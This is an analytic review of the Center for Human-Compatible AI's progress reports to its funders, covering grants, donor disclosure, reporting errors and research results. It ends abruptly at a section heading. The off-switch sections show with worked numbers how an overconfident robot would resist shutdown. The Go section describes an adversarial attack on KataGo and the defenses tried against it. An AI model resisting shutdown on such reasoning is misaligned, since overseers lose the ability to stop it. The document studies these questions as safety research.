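# The Center for Human-Compatible AI's progress reports to its funders, 2016–2023

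## The center, its founding grant and its public reports

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Cornell University and the University of Michigan. Its researchers work on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that people can no longer control. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, founded the center in 2016. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is dated August 29, the day of the launch. The center's funding has come mainly from gifts by foundations and individuals. It published three progress reports between 2020 and 2023. To judge from them what the gifts achieved, a reader first needs to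 know what the center undertook to do, who paid for it, and which years the reports cover.

### What CHAI set out to do

Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, says the center aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems" that stay under human control even when they match or exceed people at making decisions. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, explains that "provably" means it must be possible to prove that a system will work across a wide range of situations, including unexpected ones, and that seeming to work is not enough.

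Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. A designer gives the machine a fixed objective, assuming it is complete and correct, and the machine pursues it. The machine has no reason to protect anything the designer forgot to include. Russell's example is social media, where software chooses what people see in order to maximize "engagement". The example shows what a fixed objective is, but Russell cites no evidence in the 2020 report for his claim that maximizing engagement has pushed users towards extremes.

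In CHAI's alternative, the new model, the machine's purpose is to help people bring about the future they prefer. It starts out uncertain about what they prefer and treats their behavior as evidence. Since it may be wrong, it has reason to act cautiously, defer to people and let them switch it off. The mathematical form of this model is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share the human's goal but only the human knows it. Russell says such machines are provably beneficial "under some conditions".

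The center therefore set out to work out the new model and persuade people to use it. Persuasion mattered because most of the world's AI researchers and AI money were committed to the standard model, and Russell thought that solutions "are irrelevant if they are ignored". This is why the progress reports contain so many talks, interviews and meetings with officials alongside the research papers. Future machines may also find solutions that people cannot predict, some with negative and perhaps irreversible results, and CHAI's *About* page states the more demanding goal of ensuring that this "cannot arise". No report on a few years' work could show success at that, so it is fairer to look for progress in developing the new model and persuading people to use it.

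### The grant of August 2016

CHAI's founding grant came from Open Philanthropy, which researches and recommends grants, mostly on behalf of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The grant gave UC Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years. CHAI announced the same figure on the day of the launch in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). Two days later, Conn described the grant as the center's primary funding in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016).

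The funder's own account is in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). UC Berkeley staff reviewed the text before publication, so it is a statement that both sides could accept. Besides Russell it has seven co-principal investigators and collaborators, a principal investigator being a professor who leads research and is formally responsible for it:

- at Berkeley, the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths
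- at Cornell, the computer scientists Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern
- at Michigan, the computer scientists Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja.

All seven investigators already held professorships. The grant did not create their research groups, and they would have kept publishing without it. This matters because the reports later credit the center with their papers.

The possible research topics were close to what became the new model. They included inferring human values from sources such as text and video, handling goals whose terms nobody has fully defined, like "health", and accounting for people's inconsistency and limited reasoning. Open Philanthropy said the center "may focus on" these topics, which left Russell free to choose others. It did not require a set number of papers or students.

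Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant were mostly about people, and the first was field-building. It expected a center to make it much easier for researchers to discuss and learn about AI safety, and perhaps to move their careers into it, so that more of them would work on the subject "than otherwise would have". It had also been investigating how philanthropists build new academic fields. It described that investigation as unfinished, but its impression was that successful efforts very commonly included funding new centers.

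It also thought the center might let researchers who already cared about safety spend more time on it and do better work. This is the hardest of the reasons to check from outside, because a list of publications doesn't show how researchers would have spent their time without the money.

Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. In 2016 many AI researchers regarded long-term safety as a fringe concern. The reports list many papers at the main conferences and many graduates who took jobs at leading departments, and both would count as evidence that the field's standing had improved.

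The last reason for the grant was Russell. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who seemed more focused on reducing the risks it worried about, and it considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation across the field. On this view, the grant was partly meant to support his lectures and his advice to governments, and a donor who agreed would consider the long lists of talks in the reports relevant.

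Open Philanthropy also considered what would happen if it gave nothing. It understood that Russell would not announce a center of this kind without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder that would consider providing it soon. Russell had applied for a large grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic science, but a decision was months away and the competition was strong. Long-term support would also make recruiting easier. This case is stronger for the founding grant than for any later one, because the center already existed and had other donors when the later grants were made. The notice also includes a first-year budget estimate and a numerical forecast of the center's progress. In 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for another five years.

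The funder's aims and the center's partly overlapped. Open Philanthropy wanted more good researchers working on AI safety in a respectable setting, while Russell wanted the field to replace its foundations. CHAI could do very well by Open Philanthropy's standard, training students who went on to all kinds of safety work, even if the field kept using the standard model much as before.

### The other funders

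Russell already had some research money when the center opened. Open Philanthropy put it at about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that makes grants for AI safety; $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research funder; and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that funds academic research. The money supported Russell and his students, and most of it was already committed or soon would be. Such grants pay for the work of one professor's group, but not for a shared staff, an annual workshop or the research of colleagues at other universities.

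Gifts to the center itself usually pass through the university. CHAI's *Donate* page asks donors to make checks payable to the UC Berkeley Foundation, which raises and holds private gifts for the campus, and to write the center's name on the memo line. One such donor is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants to organizations concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds most of these grants. According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made CHAI one of four recommendations in a report on safeguarding the long-term future.

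The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a separate charity that hires people and buys services for university research groups, including CHAI. Funders give money to BERI, which spends it on the center's behalf. One such gift was meant to provide CHAI's interns with research stipends, software and computer time for experiments, according to a notice from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna make many of their grants. An earlier grant, from November 2019, included a year's support for machine learning researchers whom BERI had hired, according to the notice in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*.

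One of the richest public universities in the world needs a charity to buy software for it, usually for administrative reasons. A public university hires into set job categories at set pay scales, and it buys through procurement rules meant to protect public money. Those rules suit a permanent post or a large contract much better than a summer intern from another country, an engineer needed next month for half a year, or a cloud computing bill that doubles when an experiment goes well. Money inside a university may also carry overhead charges or restrictions on its use. A small charity can often sign the contract in days, and the time saved can matter a good deal to a center that depends on students and short projects.

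The arrangement makes the center's funding harder to trace. A gift to BERI for CHAI's benefit does not have to pass through the university's accounts, so the gifts Berkeley received are only part of what donors spent on the center. The two organizations were close from the start. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* records that Andrew Critch helped to launch both while on leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. Critch became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018.

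### Three reports in seven years

CHAI's public reports are as follows.

| Date on the report | Period covered | Length | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2020 | The "first four years", from 2016 | 38 pages, of which 13 are a list of publications | PDF |
| April 2022 | July 2020 to December 2021 | 17 pages | PDF |
| May 31, 2023 | May 2022 to May 2023 | One long web page | Web page |

CHAI appears to have published no separate report for 2017, 2018 or 2019, so readers have to rely on the 2020 report for all three years. The Timelines chronology, which runs to April 2018, lists workshops, papers, new staff and a new logo, but no progress report. Donors who wanted information sooner could consult outside sources such as *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, which reviews research from 2017 to help people decide where to give and has a section on CHAI. Funders may also have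 received private reports, as is common with large grants.

The reports leave a gap between periods and repeat some items. Russell (2022), *CHAI Progress Report*, stops at December 2021 and the next report starts in May 2022, so neither period covers January to April 2022. Both reports still include the full-time appointment in April 2022 of Jonathan Stray, who works on recommender systems, the software that picks what users see online. The 2022 report's period begins in July 2020, but its list of talks starts with Russell's Turing Lecture in London in May 2020 and a speech to the World Peace Forum that June. The 2020 report lists both talks too, so a donor adding up talks across the reports would count them twice.

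The dates on the covers also don't always show when the text was written or what period it covers. The introduction to the 2022 report mostly repeats the 2020 text, including the sentence introducing an account of the center's "first four years and its plans for the future". The new material starts on the sixth page. The 2023 report is dated May 31 but describes in the past tense a workshop held on June 16–18, including participants' reactions, so someone must have added to the page later. Its main totals cover May 2022 through April 2023.

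In December 2026, the "Annual Reports" menu on CHAI's website still listed only the report for May 2022 to May 2023. The reports were never annual, and donors have no public progress report for the three and a half years since mid-2023.

### How CHAI acknowledges its donors

Donors are nearly anonymous in the reports. Russell wrote in 2020 that the center's main support came as gifts from "donor organizations and individuals". The 2022 and 2023 reports refer instead to gifts from "independent donors" who share an interest in the center's objective. None of the three reports includes a list of donors or an acknowledgment of any, and the long appendix to the 2020 report consists entirely of publications. The 2020 report does mention Tallinn and FLI, but only Tallinn as the source of a viewing figure for a short film about autonomous weapons and FLI as an organization that Russell advises.

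The 2022 and 2023 reports each have a section with "funding" in its title, but these sections cover appointments, visitors and workshops and give no sums of money. The 2022 section is titled "Hires, new affiliates, CHAI workshops and other demographics and funding related info", and the title of the 2023 section ends in "funding related activity". The closest either report comes to naming a funder is in another part of the 2023 report, where Russell describes an NSF workshop held in October 2022 as the center's first with government funding.

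The center's website discloses more about its funding. The CHAI "About" page lists Open Philanthropy, FLI, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California institute for information technology research, as sponsors, and BERI as a partner organization. SFF is on neither list, although the center had thanked it publicly. In a news item of December 20, 2020, CHAI (2020) announced the dollar amounts of two SFF donations, one to the center through the UC Berkeley Foundation and one to BERI for its joint work with the center. CHAI was evidently willing to publish such figures, but its 38-page progress report from less than three months earlier had none.

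## The 2020 report on the first four years

In the report of September 30, 2020, Russell argues for the value of the center's first four years mainly by listing fourteen "specific outputs" and explaining why each matters. He then profiles four former students, describes the center's influence on researchers, the public and governments, and sets out research plans. A long appendix lists publications. Russell does not compare the results with any target from 2016.

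Three of the fourteen outputs are books. Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for general readers and, with Peter Norvig, the fourth edition of their AI textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use. Brian Christian, an affiliate who had attended the center's seminars and workshops, wrote *The Alignment Problem*, which came out just after the report. Of the rest, ten are papers or groups of papers, and one is a long survey of how AI research bears on human survival.

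The reasons vary in quality. For the papers on "inverse reward design", Russell explains a mechanism that a donor can check by reading them. The machine treats the reward its designer wrote down as noisy evidence of what the designer wanted. Because that evidence is reliable mainly in situations like those the machine trained in, the machine takes fewer risks elsewhere. For a paper on attacks that defeat seemingly robust control systems, Russell predicts that it "will encourage" researchers to care more about worst-case performance, and a donor can only wait to see whether it does.

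### The assistance game

Many of the papers develop the assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a Berkeley PhD student, set it out with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward after each step. The reward depends on the state of the world, their actions, and θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

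The paper dates from June 2016, two months before the center opened. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) also credits Alan Fern and colleagues, who published a similar model in 2014. CHAI's donors therefore funded the development of an idea that already existed.

The result that bears most directly on human control comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which gives a robot three options: act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to block it. Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 probability to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability to it being worth -10, and the human blocks only bad actions.

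| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | -10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0, because the human blocks it | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best option, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human blocks exactly the bad actions, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. At 99% confidence that the action is good, waiting yields 9.9 and acting yields 9.8, so a small incentive remains.

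Russell admits that a robot that starts from wrong assumptions may come to believe it knows human preferences perfectly, and then it "can still resist shutdown". For example, a robot might be wrongly certain that an action is worth +10, while the human overseeing it wrongly blocks 5% of good actions. The robot calculates that acting yields 10 and waiting yields 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so it acts. If the action is really worth -10, the human loses the chance to stop it, which is what the off switch was meant to provide.

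The same arithmetic gives a general condition for when the robot should wait. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let the human err at rate *e*, both in blocking good actions and in allowing bad ones. Waiting is then worth 10(*p* - *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* - 1), so waiting is better only while *p* is below 1 - *e*. If the human is right 95% of the time, the robot defers until its confidence passes 95%, so safety depends on the robot's confidence matching its accuracy.

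Designers can't solve this by making the robot very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond the right level makes the robot less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. Deference isn't always right either. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

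*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) later narrowed the result further, with examples in which an error in the programmed reward function removes the incentive to accept shutdown. Carey argued for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that programmers got one small, verified module right.

The original proof also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a CHAI paper that Russell co-wrote. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system, either the old or the new. Only the human knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair's expected payoff is 1. The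 payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking, since a mistake there does little harm, and asks only about new-version code, which could crash the computer. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less.

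Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the machine would choose to get the human's answer. A machine whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it. It might also mistake a "yes" for a "no", which can make deferring worth less than acting.

Russell's account of the off-switch paper is fair because he makes this admission. The report's overview is less careful and states without qualification that machines built on the new model "allow themselves to be switched off". A donor who read only the overview would get a stronger claim than the mathematics supports.

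### The evidence of influence

Russell relies mostly on counts to show the center's influence on other researchers. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research started by the CHAI student Rohin Shah, had over 1,700 email subscribers, and its team had summarized almost 1,500 papers. The summaries are useful, and anyone can inspect them. The subscriber count measures reach, but a donor can't tell from it how many readers were new to the subject or did anything differently after reading. Russell also reports, without giving numbers, that the admissions committee of Berkeley's AI lab, which included several CHAI investigators, saw more applicants mention the center.

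"A little over 50%" of the participants in the center's annual workshop in 2020 reported making significant changes to their work as a result of it. Russell doesn't say how many people answered, how the question was worded or what "significant" meant. The figure would represent about 76 people if all 150 participants answered, and about 21 if 40 did. Past participants had recommended most of the guests, so many may have already been sympathetic when they arrived.

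A survey like this can show that people found the workshop useful and believed it had affected them, but not how many would have changed their work anyway. Researchers change direction often, and someone who accepts an invitation to a safety workshop may already be moving towards the subject. CHAI could have asked invitees who didn't come the same question. If 35% of them had also reported significant changes over the same months, the workshop could account for only about 15 of the 50 percentage points. The comparison would still be rough, because people who attend differ from those who don't.

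Quotations from named people cover fewer people but tell a donor more about each. The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that *Human Compatible* "made me a convert to Russell's concerns". In CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019), the intern Matthew Rahtz described leaving with a "very different view on what kind of research is valuable". Both describe a change of mind and its cause. However, CHAI chose the quotations and was unlikely to print one from an intern whose views hadn't changed.

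The part on governments lists contacts with officials. Russell advised the UN Secretary General, the president of France and the CIA, among others, but he doesn't report what he advised or what they did about it. An outsider can follow up two items, the written comments on the EU's 2019 assessment list for trustworthy AI and on the 2020 US guidance for regulating AI applications. Comparing those comments with the final texts would show whether officials took up any of CHAI's proposals, but Russell doesn't do this.

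### Whose work the report counts

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has relied on the center's own lists. Its *Center for Human-Compatible AI* refers readers to the progress report for an "extensive list" of technical papers and other achievements.

The appendix has 183 entries, counting each title once, whether a book, paper, preprint or patent application. Russell gives no rule for inclusion. Joseph Halpern of Cornell wrote or co-wrote 27 entries and Michael Wellman of Michigan 11, together about a fifth of the total. The first entry, by Halpern and two colleagues, is about leader election, or how a network of computers picks one member to coordinate the rest. Wellman's entries include a guest editorial, studies of market manipulation and a paper dated 2012, four years before the center existed. Both professors were founding investigators, so their work belongs on a list of members'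 publications, but it is poor evidence of what the center's money achieved.

Every tenth entry, from the 10th to the 180th, makes a sample of eighteen. Under a generous rule, an entry is relevant if its title is about machines that learn what people want, machines that work with or around people, or the safety and failures of AI systems, or if Russell also lists it among the fourteen outputs. Nine of the eighteen are relevant by this rule, including "Should Robots be Obedient?" and a paper on human-robot interaction in truck convoys. The other nine cover subjects such as the logic of causation, missing data in statistics and where people look when they choose between options. Because the sample is so small, the true share of relevant entries could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

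The appendix also leaves out some work. On October 5, five days after the report's date, CHAI (2020) announced that the machine learning conference NeurIPS had accepted seven papers by CHAI researchers. The appendix omits at least two of them, including one on a new test for machines that learn by imitation.

The shorter list of fourteen outputs is a better guide, because Russell excluded the Michigan and Cornell groups from it. He also acknowledges shared credit. For instance, one result, on how two computer programs can come to cooperate by inspecting each other, began as Andrew Critch's work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

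Acknowledgments are a stricter test than membership, since authors use them to name their funders. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank CHAI and Open Philanthropy, but also the Future of Life Institute, the National Science Foundation and another Berkeley center, so CHAI's donors can claim only part of the credit for that paper.

### The four alumni

The profiles cover students "who received significant training from CHAI or CHAI PIs" (principal investigators). This wording includes people whom one of the center's professors trained in another laboratory.

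| Alumnus | Citations in 2020 | Link to the center | Post in the 2020 report | Latest post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 1,201 | Worked with Dragan while in Shankar Sastry's laboratory | Assistant professor, Stanford | Associate professor, Stanford (2026) |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 697 | Worked with Dragan, Sastry and others | Assistant professor, Princeton | Assistant professor, Princeton (2026) |
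| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 519 | Advisers were Russell, Dragan and Abbeel | Assistant professor, MIT, from 2021 | Associate professor, MIT (2026) |
| Rohin Shah | 72 | Joined in 2017 from programming languages research | Research scientist, DeepMind | Google DeepMind (2025) |

The two people with the most citations have the weakest links to the center. Sadigh came from another Berkeley laboratory and finished her PhD in 2017, within about a year of the center's opening. Russell counts 33 of her 44 papers since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals. But the four he gives as examples of her work on human goals and preferences all date from 2018 or later, after her PhD. They show that she shares the center's interests as a Stanford professor, which is good for the field but weak evidence that CHAI influenced her.

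Fisac, too, was trained partly outside CHAI. CHAI's *Jaime Fernandez Fisac* describes him as a PhD student from 2013, three years before the center opened, and mentions the guidance of Dragan and Griffiths, both CHAI professors. Robohub's *Safe Robot Learning on Hardware with Jaime Fernández Fisac* (2019) instead lists Sastry, Claire Tomlin and Dragan as the professors he worked with, so someone who read only the CHAI page would give the center too much credit.

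The case is stronger for Hadfield-Menell, whose advisers were all CHAI investigators and whose thesis work was on the assistance game. Shah's profile describes a change of field, but Russell doesn't discuss whether Shah would have moved into AI safety without the center.

In 2020 Russell thought all four were likely to contribute substantially to aligning AI with human values, and their later careers fit that forecast fairly well. Stanford University's page on Dorsa Sadigh lists her as an associate professor, on partial leave until May 2027. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, according to Boston University's page on him. Jaime Fernández Fisac describes himself on his web page as a founding member of the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, and in April 2026 his Safe Robotics Lab announced a paper on reducing misalignment in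 systems that learn from human feedback. Shah took the DeepMind job and was still working on safety there in 2025. Strong Berkeley graduates often get good jobs, so the subjects these four chose to work on are better evidence of CHAI's influence than the positions they hold.

### What became of the plans

The plans at the end of the report have no dates, budgets or milestones. Russell thought AI researchers were unlikely to abandon the standard model without "convincing evidence that the new model can replace it in practice". He suggested trying the new model in recommender systems, digital assistants, personal robots, financial advice and design software.

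Progress on assistance games was slow. In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, wrote that the games had still "only been explored in simple settings", mostly with about ten possible goals or fewer. They turned to a more complex setting, the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to infer from the person's moves which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible structures to help build.

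A standard training method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lowered its reward. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting by using a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next move, then searching through possible sequences of moves to pick the assistant's action. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the structure and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

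This was real progress on the 2020 plan, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI, so donors can reasonably claim some of the credit. But the result was in a game, and the researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer and is the dominant way of training general AI assistants. They left the use of assistance games in language models to future work.

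Dragan has also worked on an approach that skips the new model's central step, inferring what a person wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to increase a person's ability to bring about the changes they want. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. If such methods do well, AI could become more helpful in the way Russell hoped without assistance games.

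Russell also wanted a theory of embedded agency, which deals with machines whose computations are part of the world they act in. Such a machine could tamper with its sensors to produce false rewards, and outside events could alter its reasoning. He thought meaningful safety guarantees would need this theory, and he hoped to work on it with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The gap still mattered in 2025, when Neth argued that an advanced machine would know it is a physical system and so could not be certain of always updating its beliefs correctly. Without that certainty, it may sometimes be rational for the machine to refuse free information, including a human's verdict on its plans.

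CHAI also planned to study how AI systems built by different people for different purposes might cooperate. One idea was for programs to advertise facts about themselves that other programs could check before agreeing to anything. The Minecraft study and the 2024 off-switch paper each involve one human and one machine, so neither advances this part of the plan.

Russell aimed for a "modest expansion" in the number of PhD students from roughly 25, including a record six who had joined that fall. He set no target number, so almost any increase would have met the aim.

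## The 2022 and 2023 reports

The reports of April 2022 and May 2023 contain more totals than Russell's 2020 report and far less explanation of why the center's research mattered. By Russell's count, CHAI researchers published 54 papers and six students finished PhDs between July 2020 and December 2021. The center also added eight graduate students, one postdoc (a researcher in a temporary post after the PhD) and eight affiliates, who are formally associated with CHAI but usually work elsewhere. For May 2022 to April 2023, Russell counts 32 papers by student researchers, four completed PhDs, two new graduate students, three new postdocs and four new affiliates.

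### Growth across the three reports

| | 2020 report | 2022 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the totals | 2016 to September 2020 | July 2020 to December 2021 | May 2022 to April 2023 |
| Publications | 183 entries of all kinds in the appendix | 54 papers by "CHAI researchers" | 32 papers by "CHAI student researchers" |
| Students said to have finished PhDs | No total | 6 | 4 |
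| New graduate students | 6 in fall 2020 | 8 | 2 |
| New postdocs | No total | 1 | 3 |
| New affiliates | No total | 8 | 4 |
| Headcount | 9 investigators, 18 affiliates, roughly 25 PhD students, 5 staff | The same figures | None |
| Annual workshop attendance | 30 (2017), 50 (2018), 90 (2019), 150 (2020) | Over 150 (2021) | Over 200 (2023) |

A donor can learn little from the drop from 54 papers to 32. The first figure covers eighteen months and the second covers twelve, so the yearly rates are 36 and 32. The first figure also includes papers by everyone at the center, while the second includes only papers by students. If professors and affiliates wrote a third of the 54 papers without students, then students wrote 24 a year in the first period, and 32 would be an increase of a third.

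The 32 papers are also hard to find in the 2023 report. Russell lists 11 under "Graduate Students". With everything listed under his own name and under the research fellows, the total is 26 different titles, including his *Nature* article on autonomous weapons. The rest must be among the affiliates' papers or missing from the list.

The number of PhD students may have fallen in the year to April 2023, although Russell had planned a modest expansion in 2020. Two graduate students joined and four finished, so there were two fewer unless he left out other arrivals. He writes that the center "continued to grow", but he reports only who joined, and a donor would also need to know who left to judge whether it grew.

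Workshop attendance, the clearest sign of growth, rose from 30 to over 200 in six years. The 2023 figure is more impressive than those for 2020 and 2021 because people had to travel to the Asilomar conference grounds in California instead of joining online. Some of the increase probably came from the surge of interest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Russell calls the 2021 workshop the fifth and the 2023 workshop the seventh, but neither report covers a sixth in 2022. He also doesn't update the 2020 survey result that just over half of participants had changed their work. For 2023 he says only that feedback was "enthusiastic".

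### How carefully CHAI kept the reports

The 2022 report repeats the 2020 headcount word for word, so it still gives the old total of 18 even though Russell announces eight new affiliates in the same report. The copied text also refers readers twice to a "Future Plans" section, which the 2022 report doesn't have.

Russell reports six PhD graduates for 2020–21, but there seem to have been five. He lists six employers, and the people who joined them are named later in the report. Karthika Mohan, who went to Oregon State University, had "finished her postdoc with CHAI". Two of the other five, Rohin Shah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, were already among the four alumni in the 2020 report, so a donor who added up the center's successes across both reports would count them twice.

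Some papers also appear more than once. In 2022 Russell lists "Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning", a paper on learning from recorded data, as both a preprint and a conference paper, and in 2023 he lists the journal version. Researchers often publish work in stages like this, but adding up the lists would count this paper three times.

The reports' dates are unreliable too. The April 2022 report includes an appointment in August 2022, and the one dated May 31, 2023 covers the June workshop and meetings in Beijing on June 8–10.

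None of these errors is large, and some of the omissions make the center look worse than it was. Russell doesn't compare the results with his 2020 plans in either report, even where CHAI had carried them out. In 2020 he wrote that some students planned a podcast series. Daniel Filan launched one that December, and the 2022 report covers it without mentioning the earlier plan. Neither report mentions the 2020 plan for a global online seminar series. The errors and omissions suggest hurried editing more than an attempt to mislead, but a donor should check any total before relying on it.

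### From explanations to lists

In 2020 Russell gave reasons for fourteen outputs, but in the new part of the 2022 report he gives mostly titles, authors and conferences. "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" compares the center's own approach with a leading alternative. Russell notes that it won a best paper award but doesn't say what it found. The 2023 report includes a paper on the emotional and political effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm. Russell had earlier claimed, without citing evidence, that social media software pushes people towards extremes. The paper's subject bears directly on that claim, but he again gives only the title.

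Talks, interviews and meetings take up much of both reports. The 2022 report lists 29 invited talks by Russell, including the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, which he says reached tens of millions of people. The 2023 report lists 37 media items under his name, compared with 13 publications. Three of the 37 concern one television interview on April 30, 2023. The list of policy meetings is more specific than the one in 2020, with dates and offices, but Russell still doesn't say what he proposed at most of the meetings.

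These activities serve the center's aim of persuading people. They also reflect how much more governments and journalists wanted advice on AI in 2023 than in 2020. But a donor can't tell from a list of interviews whether anyone came to prefer the new model, or whether Russell would have received the same invitations without the center.

### The attack on Go programs

The main research example in the 2023 report is an attack on programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

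Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see the network's internal settings. When the adversary looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first played weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

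The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, so the researchers tested the attack at several levels of search. The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version with the passing rule and no search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate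 could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

Russell calls this a "simple way" to win, using a "silly strategy that no human would fall for". The second description is fair, since amateur players beat the adversary. But finding the strategy took a lot of computing, about 14% as much as KataGo's own training. Once found, it was simple enough for a person to copy. A Go expert among the researchers learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

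CHAI shares credit for the Go paper with other institutions. Five of the eleven authors gave Berkeley as an affiliation. Wang, who contributed equally with Gleave, was at MIT, and five authors, including Gleave, belonged to FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit. The paper credits Russell with guidance and feedback. It extends the attack on control systems from the 2020 report. Russell had predicted that the earlier attack would make researchers care more about worst-case performance. The Go paper led at least one developer, KataGo's team, to begin training its program on ring positions in December 2022.

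The newer KataGo's defense worked only against the attack it was designed for. Wang and colleagues found that the original adversary lost all 50 games against this version when it examined 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the training on ring positions that KataGo's developer had continued and expanded. For the second, they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design first used for images, in case the old type was the cause of the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defense.

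| Defense | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more such positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the work for general readers, reports that the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. Another adversary beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 positions but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round test, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so a more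 efficient way to find attacks might make this kind of training work.

Russell uses the Go result to argue that AI systems need proof of safety, and it is good evidence for that. It is much weaker evidence for the new model, because KataGo failed even though its objective, winning the game, was complete and correct. Uncertainty about what people want would not have helped it judge a ring of stones.

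### The first government-funded workshop

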